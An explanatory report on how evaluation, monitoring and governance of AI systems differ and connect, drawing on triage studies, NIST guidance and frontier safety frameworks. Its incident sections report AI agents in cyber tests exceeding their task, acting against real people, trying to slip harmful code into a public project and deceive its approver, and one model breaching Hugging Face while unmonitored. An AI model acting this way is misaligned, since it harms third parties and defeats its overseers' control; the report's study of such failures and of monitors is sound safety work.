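# Evaluation, monitoring and governance of AI: how the three functions differ and fit together

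## What evaluation, monitoring and governance each do

Developers, users and governments keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems in check mainly through evaluation, monitoring and governance. Evaluation means testing a model or system under chosen conditions to learn what it can do, tends to do or fails to do. Monitoring means collecting and checking information about a system while it is in use. Governance covers the rules, roles and decisions that determine what people must test and monitor, and what happens as a result. All three apply both to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and to software that one hospital department runs, though different organisations do the work.

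The three functions differ most clearly in what they produce. Evaluation produces a measurement, such as an error rate. Monitoring produces a signal that something may have changed or gone wrong. Governance produces a decision, for instance to release or withdraw a system.

### The system and its life

Hospital triage is a convenient example. Emergency department staff have to decide who sees a doctor first, and many departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, under-triage (ranking a patient as less urgent than they are) risks late recognition of life-threatening illness, while over-triage diverts scarce staff and beds to people who could have waited. Even trained nurses misjudge a substantial minority of cases. Suppose a hospital installs an AI assistant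 that reads the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs and proposes a level, which the nurse can accept or overrule.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The triage assistant fits this definition. The model is only one component of it, the trained program that turns an input into an output. Here it is a large language model, which has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. The system also includes standing instructions, a link to patient records, a screen for the nurse and perhaps a rule that sends certain patients straight to a human. If the vendor rewrites the instructions, the hospital has a different system even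 though the model is unchanged.

A developer builds the model or the system, and a deployer uses it. The triage assistant probably has two developers (the laboratory that trained the model and the company that built the product) and one deployer (the hospital). NIST points out that developers often do not know how others will use what they build, and that deployers may not recognise the risks specific to their own use.

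The lifecycle of an AI system runs through design, training, internal use, release, operation, change and retirement, though papers divide it differently. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) lists six phases, from setting objectives to operation and maintenance, and has no phase for internal use. That omission does little harm for hospital software. It matters more for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a developer may use such a model for its own coding and research well before releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment, and it means the system is already in operation before release.

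### Evaluation

An evaluation measures how a system performs on particular tasks under particular conditions. It can take place at any stage once there is something to test, and it is the main source of evidence before release, when there is no record of use.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, ran a large one. They took 39,375 past cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, stripped out the identities, and gave seven language models of the 2025 generation the age, symptoms and recorded vital signs of each patient. Every model received the same prompt. The researchers then compared the models' levels with those that 25 physicians had assigned at the time, using quadratic weighted kappa:

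κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of patients whom the physician put at level i and the model at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two had chosen independently, each at their usual rates. Agreement no better than chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Because the weight is a square, a disagreement of four levels counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. All seven models tended to over-triage, and their scores ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 in its Instant mode to 0.467 for DeepSeek.

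Those numbers are useful, but they measure only agreement with the physicians, whose own judgement served as the standard. Nobody followed the patients up, so the study did not measure whether the sickest people got care in time. For each model, the researchers also dropped the answers that came back in an unusable form (between 2.1% and 9.6% of cases), but a working hospital could not drop those patients.

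A test is also a poor measure of a system that has already seen the answers. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* reports that a model called URGENTIAPARSE scored a perfect 1.0 on the cases it had trained on and about 0.5 on cases held back for validation, and attributes the gap to memorisation. Only the lower score helps a hospital judge how the model would perform on new patients.

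Test conditions also affect the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies in a set of cases written by clinicians. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) suspected that the cause was the exam format, which forced the tool to pick a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions. They gave five models an asthma emergency, both with lettered options and with free-text answers. GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in 4 of 25 trials but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text trials. Two Google models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models scored 25 out of 25 in both formats.

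This is good evidence that the test format can cause failures, but it does not rule out real failures in the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, the system that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested, so they tested models directly. When they ran the original study's prompts word for word, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a diabetic emergency in only 9 of 16 variants, although every model had handled the diabetic case perfectly when the researchers used their own wording. An evaluation result applies to a particular system, prompt and scoring rule, so anyone relying on it for clinical use still has to argue that it carries over.

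### Monitoring

Monitoring tracks what the system is doing now and whether that still looks right. It begins when the system goes into use and has no natural end until the system is retired.

Monitoring needs a baseline to show which readings are unusual. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) therefore treats going live as a separate phase for setting that baseline, and calls monitoring without it "observation without calibration." In the paper's example, a government department uses an assistant to sort incoming letters. During the first weeks of service, the department records what kinds of letters arrive, how accurately and quickly the assistant routes them, and whether it treats demographic groups alike. Staff use these figures to set normal ranges and alert thresholds.

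The triage assistant would need the same treatment. Suppose it puts a fifth of patients at level 2 in its first two months, and then one month the share drops to an eighth, which triggers an alert. The cause might be a mild winter or a new clinic nearby. It might also be drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to correct outputs, that can make earlier test results invalid. For example, the nurses might have started using a new template for their notes that the model processes poorly. The alert alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, so somebody has to investigate, often by running a new test.

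Some failures go unnoticed unless people look for them. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary algorithm used at many hospitals, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of admissions. The missed patients don't appear in a log of alerts, so a hospital has to compare the log with later diagnoses to find them. That takes time, access to records and a staff member assigned to the task.

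### Governance

Tests and alerts can't settle what level of error is acceptable, who answers for it, or what to do next, so these questions are left to governance. Nedos and colleagues also asked their models which patients needed admission. Qwen 3 flagged about 79% of the patients whom physicians admitted, but correctly classified only 57% of those they sent home. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were roughly 75% and 76%. A hospital that has spare beds and most wants to avoid missed cases might reasonably choose Qwen, but a crowded one would not. More testing would make the percentages more precise, but the hospital would still have to decide which errors are more acceptable.

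NIST states that its framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Each organisation decides this for itself, within legal requirements. NIST also calls for human judgement in choosing metrics and threshold values.

Governance covers the longest period of the three functions. It begins before there is anything to test, with the decision whether to build or buy a triage assistant at all, and ends with the assistant's orderly retirement. In between, it assigns roles. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists concrete outcomes, makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk and calls for organisations to decide in advance who may disengage or deactivate a system that does not work as intended. In the hospital, that means deciding whether the charge nurse can switch the assistant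 off at night or has to wait for the IT department.

A rule can't be enforced without measurements. A hospital board can cap under-triage at 5% and, if nobody measures it, never learn that the true figure is 12%. Alsayed (2026) argues in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that much of what is called AI governance only observes. Organisations publish metrics and keep dashboards, but nothing in their procedures connects a bad number to a restriction, a repair or a halt. If nobody has a duty to act on a dashboard, the organisation has monitoring but no governance. Alsayed proposes a set of scores and escalation states for deployed systems. Another layer of scores may not be what is missing, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on that remedy.

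### Cases on the boundary

Official usage does not always distinguish evaluation from monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the main US government report on the subject, defines monitoring as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous,'" and gives tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering as examples. It covers systems from the point when they are in at least partial working operation. Under this definition, timing determines which term applies. If the hospital runs 500 old cases through the assistant the day before it goes live, that is evaluation, but running the same cases a month later is monitoring.

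The breadth suits a report about everything that happens after deployment, but it is less helpful for working out which kind of evidence one has, because the two runs of 500 cases share the same strengths and blind spots. The rest of this report therefore distinguishes evaluation from monitoring by who sets the conditions. Evaluation means arranging a task to learn something about the system, whether before or after deployment, while monitoring means observing the system in ordinary use without choosing what it handles.

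Repeated testing after release is then still evaluation. Shadow mode, in which the assistant processes real patients' cases as they arrive but no nurse sees its proposals, is harder to classify. It fits better under evaluation because the hospital has set the decisive condition, that nobody acts on the output, and usually does so to decide whether to go live. Kandikatla and Radeljić list it under monitoring, which is not a serious mistake, as the data do arrive live.

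Monitoring can also come before release. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. (The document calls AI "super intelligence", following a change of wording under President Trump reported in DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.) The agencies are concerned about agents that take significant actions nobody instructed and so breach the limits their operators set. They advise developers to route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway and to watch for unexpected activity. They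 expect agents to find and exploit weak points frequently.

Evaluation and monitoring can thus run on the same agent at the same time. The test scores the agent on the task the developer set, and the monitor checks what else the agent does.

In red-teaming, people or other models play the attacker and try to make a system fail. This is evaluation because the attackers choose the conditions. Red-teaming can also target things other than the model. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend red-teaming the controls around an agent before relying on them. A separate practice covers validating the monitors, which are also software and have a miss rate that people can measure.

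Audits mix the three functions. An auditor checks an organisation against a standard or its own claims, and may run new tests, read old logs or interview staff. The tests count as evaluation, and the logs are a product of monitoring. A mandate and an obligation to respond to the findings make this work an audit, and both belong to governance. Chakraborty's survey of the literature distinguishes internal, external, third-party and regulatory audits by who carries them out.

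Automatic blocking, in which software detects a problem and stops it with no person involved, combines monitoring and governance rather than adding a fourth function. Suppose the triage assistant may never propose level 4 or 5 for a patient whose blood oxygen is below a set value. Reading the value and comparing it with the limit is monitoring. Setting the limit and deciding to block is governance, which someone did months before the software applied the rule. The agencies' guidance likewise has operators write a control policy with intended responses to defined scenarios, then build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. If the limit turns out to be wrong, the fault lies with whoever chose it and whoever failed to review it.

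### How official schemes divide the work

The three-part division is only a convenient way to sort the work, and official schemes divide the same activities differently.

The best-known alternative is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and now being revised by NIST. It has four functions. Under Govern, organisations set policies, roles and culture, which apply across the other three functions. Under Map, they establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, they analyse and track those risks, and under Manage, they prioritise and act on them.

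Evaluation fits fairly well under Measure, but monitoring is split between Measure and Manage. Measure 2.4 covers monitoring a system's functionality and behaviour in production. Manage 4.1 covers implementing monitoring plans after deployment, along with user feedback, appeals, overrides, incident response and decommissioning. The split has some logic, since collecting the data is a kind of measurement and acting on them is management. Decisions are also spread across functions. After completing Map, an organisation should be ready to make an initial go/no-go decision on a system, and under Manage 1.1 it decides again whether development or deployment should proceed. A good part of governance, in the sense used here, therefore lies outside Govern.

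Other bodies divide the work differently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government for Congress, organises its AI framework around governance, data, performance and monitoring, which is close to the three-part division with data quality added. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, gives its examiners sixteen components, including testing, performance monitoring, governance and accountability, and internal audit. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which the October 2026 practices for agents draw on, has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The table shows roughly how the terms correspond.

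| Scheme | Evaluation | Monitoring | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Measure | Measure and Manage | Govern, plus decisions in Map and Manage |
| GAO accountability framework | Performance, partly Data | Monitoring | Governance |
| OCC framework for bank examiners | Testing | Performance monitoring | Governance and accountability; internal audit is separate |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Mostly Identify | Detect | Govern, with Respond and Recover for action |

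### Where the three functions came from

The schemes disagree partly because the functions developed in different professions. Evaluation comes from machine-learning research, where progress has long meant a better score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. The classic example is the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which began in 2010. Benchmarks let researchers rank rival models easily, and they remain the most widely used tool for evaluating AI. They were not designed to show whether a product is safe for a hospital's patients. Rao and colleagues note that current benchmarks do not measure what happens when a model is used within a larger system and workflow.

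AI monitoring grew out of software operations and product surveillance. By 2008 software developers were converging on DevOps, which joins writing software to running it and builds automated checks into the whole process. MLOps later adapted this to machine learning, where a program can go wrong without any change to its code because the data have changed. Chakraborty traces post-market monitoring for AI to medical-device and product-safety law, under which a manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. A software engineer watches error rates and response times, while a device regulator wants to hear about injured patients. A hospital using the triage assistant needs to track both. Security specialists have also been moving toward continuous monitoring. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security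 model based on continuous monitoring and updating.

Governance came from corporate risk management and from regulation. NIST took its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, an international standard that applies to any organisation's risks. It advises firms to handle AI within their wider risk processes, alongside cybersecurity and privacy. A draft that NIST opened for comment in October 2026, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), goes further and would have executives weigh AI risks in the same financial and reputational terms as any other risk. Regulation adds duties that a firm cannot trade off against its other priorities. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity.

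## How each function supports the others from training to retirement

Evaluation, monitoring and governance each depend on the other two, which makes six links. Some matter most before release, and others once the system is in use.

### From training to release

Testing starts with governance decisions about what to test, at which stage, and how good the result has to be. For the triage assistant, the hospital board might require a trial on the hospital's own past cases, separate results for children, and a repeat whenever the vendor changes the model. Without these decisions, testers tend to measure whatever they already have data for. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues called this "streetlight effect" a major challenge for monitoring, and it applies equally to testing.

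A frontier developer also has to decide how early to start managing risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge earlier, during development, and rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. Tests required only before public release may therefore come too late to cover internal deployment.

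Testers need access as well as instructions, and this too depends on governance. In its first year AISI chose to concentrate on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available. But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit that model for testing before its launch on 1 September 2026, although similar US organisations got access. Without access, AISI could not give the British government any test results for Mythos 5.1 before the launch.

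When testers do get access, their results give decision-makers grounds to release a system, restrict it or send it back. A single score is rarely enough. If the triage assistant agrees with senior nurses on 94% of cases, the board still needs to know how many of the other 6% it under-triaged, and how badly. The board therefore needs the number of cases, the test conditions and the kinds of failure along with the score, or it will have to rely on the vendor's assurances.

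Frontier developers often tie the decision to a capability threshold, which is a preset level of ability at which they must add stronger safeguards or halt. Managers have to choose which ability to limit and set the level, and evaluators need a test that measures that ability. Without that test, the threshold is useless, just as a cap on under-triage is useless if nobody measures under-triage.

Evaluation also helps the hospital set up monitoring. The hospital can take provisional normal ranges from the tests before it has any live figures. Rao and colleagues note that correct answers in live use are often late, expensive or unavailable, so the hospital can't always track the error rate directly. It can use the test results to choose a quicker measure. If the assistant made most of its test errors on very short nurses' notes, the hospital can track the share of short notes and get a warning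 the same day.

Several workshop participants weren't sure that this groundwork happens. One asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and others called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Without them, whoever sets the alert level has to guess, and may set it so tight that staff are overwhelmed by false alarms or so loose that problems raise no alert and staff are falsely reassured.

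### From operation to retirement

Once the system is live, monitoring depends on governance for logging rules, staff and authority. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of more than 300 works, treat resistance to attack as a requirement for the whole lifecycle. They recommend red-teaming and stress tests before deployment. During deployment, they recommend logging prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it), continuously measuring how often attacks succeed, and having procedures for escalating incidents and applying fixes. They attribute many failures of current practice to organisations that treat governance as an afterthought. This does serious harm to monitoring, because organisations can't go back and record what a system did before they started logging it.

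Logging also raises questions that engineers can't settle alone. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and someone has to decide how long to keep the logs and who may read them. Rao and colleagues heard repeated complaints about cost and the difficulty of hiring qualified people. One participant warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence." A dashboard that an untrained employee checks once a week may be worse than none, because managers will believe the system is properly monitored.

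Evaluation should then use what monitoring finds. A failure in real use can become a test case that every later version has to pass. The hospital also has reason to rerun the old tests when its patients change or the vendor releases a new model, though workshop participants described keeping up with vendors' rapid releases as a struggle. Without updates from monitoring, the test set slowly goes out of date, and the hospital ends up measuring how well the assistant would have handled patients from two years ago. Developers who tune the system on the cases they collected also need to keep some fresh ones for testing, or they risk the memorisation seen with URGENTIAPARSE.

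Monitoring also gives the people who govern a system grounds to act once it is in use. The hospital could warn its nurses, stop using the assistant for children, return to the previous version or switch it off. The proportionate response depends on how many failures there were, how bad they were and whether they are still happening. Alsayed's complaint about metrics with no procedure attached also came up in the workshops, where one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected."

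The hospital can use the same records when it retires the assistant. They show which departments still rely on it and will need a replacement. If the hospital kept the difficult cases, it also has a first test set for the successor, and the board can base its requirements for the new system on the old one's failures.

### An invented example with numbers

The following figures are invented. A company has built an assistant that answers the public's questions about medicines, and a failure is an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. The assistant passes 3,000 tests with no failure. If p is the true failure rate and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

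(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

If an assistant gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 tests, its failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. If the true rate were ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, the assistant would pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time (0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.74), so a clean result wouldn't require careless testing or unusual luck. But if the public asked it a million questions a day, it would still give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

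The company could have run 30,000 tests, which would have given it about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Clinicians would have had to write or check all 30,000 cases, and whether to pay for that work is a governance decision. Before launch, the managers could also have asked whether they were willing to go ahead when 3,000 clean tests were still compatible with a failure rate near 1 in 1,000, which would mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

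A monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers would raise 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day, so about one alert in twelve would be real. False alerts outnumber correct ones because there are 10,000 times as many good answers as bad ones. The reviewers can read 300 alerts a day. If they took them in random order, they would find about 25 of the 100 failures. Another 65 would be in alerts that nobody opens, and 10 would never raise an alert.

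A less sensitive monitor might serve the company better. For example, a stricter setting might catch only 70% of failures but wrongly flag just 0.02% of good answers.

| Per day | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Good answers flagged | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| Total alerts | about 1,090 | about 270 |
| Alerts that reviewers can read | 300 | all |
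| Failures that reviewers find | about 25 | 70 |

With the stricter setting, reviewers find almost three times as many failures. The company could instead keep the sensitive setting and hire between three and four times as many reviewers. It could block every flagged answer automatically, which would stop 90 dangerous answers but withhold about 1,000 good ones, some from people who urgently need them. It could also bar questions about dosage altogether, or accept the remaining failures. The company can calculate the consequences of each option, but choosing among them and deciding who is accountable for the remaining failures are governance tasks.

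The example also assumes that the monitor's 90% catch rate is known. As with the Epic Sepsis Model, reviewers can't learn it from the alerts alone. They could also read unflagged answers, but only about 1 in 100,000 of those is a failure, so a team reading 300 a day would expect to find about one every eleven months. The practical way to measure the catch rate is to evaluate the monitor by feeding it known failures and counting how many it flags.

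### An AI agent inside a hospital records system

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a system with nearly all of these links in place. Canvas Medical, which sells an electronic health record (EHR) system, built an agent called Hyperscribe that turns the audio of a patient's visit into entries in the patient's chart. The software transcribes the conversation, picks out instructions such as a new prescription, fills in the details of each, and converts them into commands for the record system. It can issue only commands from a predefined list. The logs cover each stage separately, so engineers can trace an error such as a wrong diagnosis code to the stage where it entered.

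For the evaluation, 20 clinicians wrote scoring rubrics for 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 synthetic. A rubric lists what a good note should contain for that patient and how much each item matters. Two clinicians worked separately on each case, and the team accepted a rubric only if it consistently scored the note its author thought best above the one they thought worst. A language model then scored notes against the rubrics. Before deploying a change, the team generated ten notes for every case with the new version and compared the scores with those of earlier versions. Shah and colleagues call the whole cycle governance, but in the narrower sense used here, governance is the rule that no change goes live without this comparison.

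The other half of the cycle began with comments that clinicians in practices using the system could leave during or after a visit. The company collected 107 of them between September and December 2025. Staff investigated each problem, and engineers changed the software where they could, ran the comparison, released the new version and read the next comments. One clinician reported that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The engineers traced this to vague instructions for telling speakers apart. They rewrote the instructions and changed the speech-to-text provider, and comments about misattribution dropped to two.

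The comments also exposed faults that the rubrics could not. For example, clinicians complained that they couldn't stop a paused recording without resuming it first, which a rubric that scores the finished note can't detect. The most common complaint, in 42 of the 107 comments, was about faulty or missing chart entries, including treatment plans that were too brief. The clinicians who wrote the rubrics had found treatment plans among the hardest things to turn into scoring criteria, so live comments were especially useful there.

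The median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions, but this is weaker evidence for the feedback cycle than it appears. The first four versions, with new prompts, guardrails and data structures, all had medians between 83.3% and 84.0%. The jump came with the fifth, when the team moved to newer models from its suppliers, and Shah and colleagues conclude that better models did more than their own engineering changes. The comparison still showed the company that the new models were worth adopting, and that smaller models could handle the simpler stages, at a saving of 20–30%, with no loss in the median score. In the last version, the team shortened the prompts and the median slipped from 94.8% to 94.3%. The score can't establish whether shorter prompts are worth that half-point drop.

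Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive remarks rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. These changes are consistent with a working cycle, but the percentages could be based on as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The comments came from early adopters, who may be keener than most users, and there was no comparison group. Canvas Medical also built the agent, paid the clinicians who wrote the rubrics, and employed or contracted several of the study's authors. I give more weight to the individual faults, such as the speaker mix-up, because readers can trace them from complaint to cause to repair.

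Computing for all seven versions cost about $25,000, or roughly $3,600 per version. The rubrics took 919 hours of clinicians' time. Once the clinicians had defined what a good note looks like, testing another version was cheap, which makes it easier for a company to retest after every change. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to produce a note ran into at least one error, but automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. A completed note can still be wrong, so a hospital would need to track accuracy as well as completion.

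### The UK institute's cyber test

In July 2026 AISI had to deal with a failure in which an evaluation created the danger. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge. Staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To find the limit of what the models could do, they gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse.

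In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it acknowledges that in several cases the agents came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

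The agent's acts began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The link from monitoring to governance worked well because the people who received the alert could get everything stopped at once. But the agent's conduct went unnoticed for up to three days because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

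The link from governance to evaluation had failed earlier. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for previous generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. No one had told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. The outdated risk decision seems to me the most instructive of these failures. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have prevented much of this but had decided not to use them here.

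AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before resuming them. It would tighten internet access by requiring staff to justify it each time they grant it. It would introduce real-time monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions. And it would redesign its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, setting limits in advance and checking that the intended solution works.

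AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that all three changes were in place and that most evaluation activity could resume. Staff had also worked with the government's National Cyber Security Centre to improve how AISI makes decisions about risk during evaluations. This last change may matter most in the long run, because a regular review of old risk decisions could keep a dangerous test from starting, whereas a better monitor shortens the time between an act and an alert. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI was testing the latest generation of models by 12 October, and the government would look at how organisations might identify and report near misses.

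AISI had run the test, monitored it and judged its own response, much as Canvas Medical did with Hyperscribe. When one organisation performs all three functions, it can stop a test within an hour of an alert, but its staff may all overlook the same problem, as they did with internet access. In its August report, AISI said it intended to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incident.

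The incident also gave evaluators a new behaviour to measure. On 28 September AISI published an evaluation of how often models carry out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so more often than the company's earlier models. In October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. A general security alarm had picked up this conduct in July, and two months later evaluators could test a new model for it without exposing real people to it.

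## The case for making tests before release the main safeguard

The case for relying mainly on tests before release starts from harms that nobody can reverse by the time a monitor detects them. In AISI's July test, the agent's conduct went unnoticed for up to three days. If the agent had set loose a self-spreading program, a quick response on the third day would have helped much less.

The other half of the case is that a developer has the most control over a model before release. At that stage it normally has the only copy. It can retrain the model, restrict it or abandon it, and no customer depends on it yet. How much control the developer keeps afterwards depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still add filters, close accounts or withdraw the product. A company that publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, can do none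 of these things, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model. When OpenAI delayed an open model to run more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as Samaa TV reported. Tests before release are therefore close to the developer's last chance to prevent misuse of an open model. The argument is weaker for a hosted chatbot, though it still holds for any harm that a user could complete before the company noticed.

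Several frontier developers have written a version of this view into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link test results to safeguards and release decisions. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy its most capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By its definition, a severe harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. One of its five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The hospital's triage assistant would not qualify, because although an under-triaged patient may die, the hospital can correct the assistant before using it on the next thousand patients.

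Another of the five criteria is that OpenAI can measure the ability. A severe risk that nobody yet knows how to test for therefore gets further research but no threshold. This limits the approach, because the company can stop a model only for dangers it has learned to measure.

### From threat model to release decision

The process begins with a threat model, an account of how a person, or the model itself, could cause a severe harm. OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity assumes that bottlenecks, such as the skilled work of finding software flaws, now hold attackers back, and that a capable model could remove those bottlenecks. The company derives two capability thresholds from this. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws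 of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers. A score set in advance indicates that a model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI can add "deep dives," such as expert red-teaming or studies by outside laboratories. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which compares them with the threshold. The group can decide that the model has crossed it, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence. The framework calls for the group to use "holistic judgment," including about how sound the tests were.

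If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards in place before it deploys the model. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. Staff then write a second report, which lists the ways the harm could still happen, the measure that addresses each and the evidence that the measure works. The advisory group recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

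Every step after the tests depends on their results. If a dangerous model scores low, the advisory group has no threshold crossing to consider, and the company adds no safeguards. The company then releases the model with a reassuring report, which may leave users and officials less careful than they would have been without one.

### Why tests have to draw out a model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A model may score badly because the prompt suits it poorly, because it lacks tools that a determined user would supply, or because its training makes it refuse. Refusals are especially misleading because a model that declines every hacking task scores zero, yet a user who gets around the refusals has access to its full ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available.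 If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, its framework suggests fine-tuning the model as well, since outsiders could do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model completes a certain attack in 5% of attempts. A tester who runs it once has a 95% chance of recording a failure. If attempts are independent, an attacker who runs it 100 times has this chance of at least one success:

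1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

The same model looks harmless in the first test and almost certain to succeed in the second.

Underestimating a model's abilities can also weaken safeguards other than the test. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most risky. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it can leave a dangerous model unmonitored if the company underestimates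 the risk.

State institutes from nine countries and the European Union have begun to agree on how to avoid such mistakes. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The network advises testers to treat elicitation as an experiment, varying the prompts, the settings and the amount of reasoning the model does, and recording each change and its effect.

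Testers should tune their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another set that they have not looked at. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five questions for first exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It counts tuning on the final questions among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, because this can make the score too high. Following the advice therefore helps testers avoid overestimates as well as underestimates.

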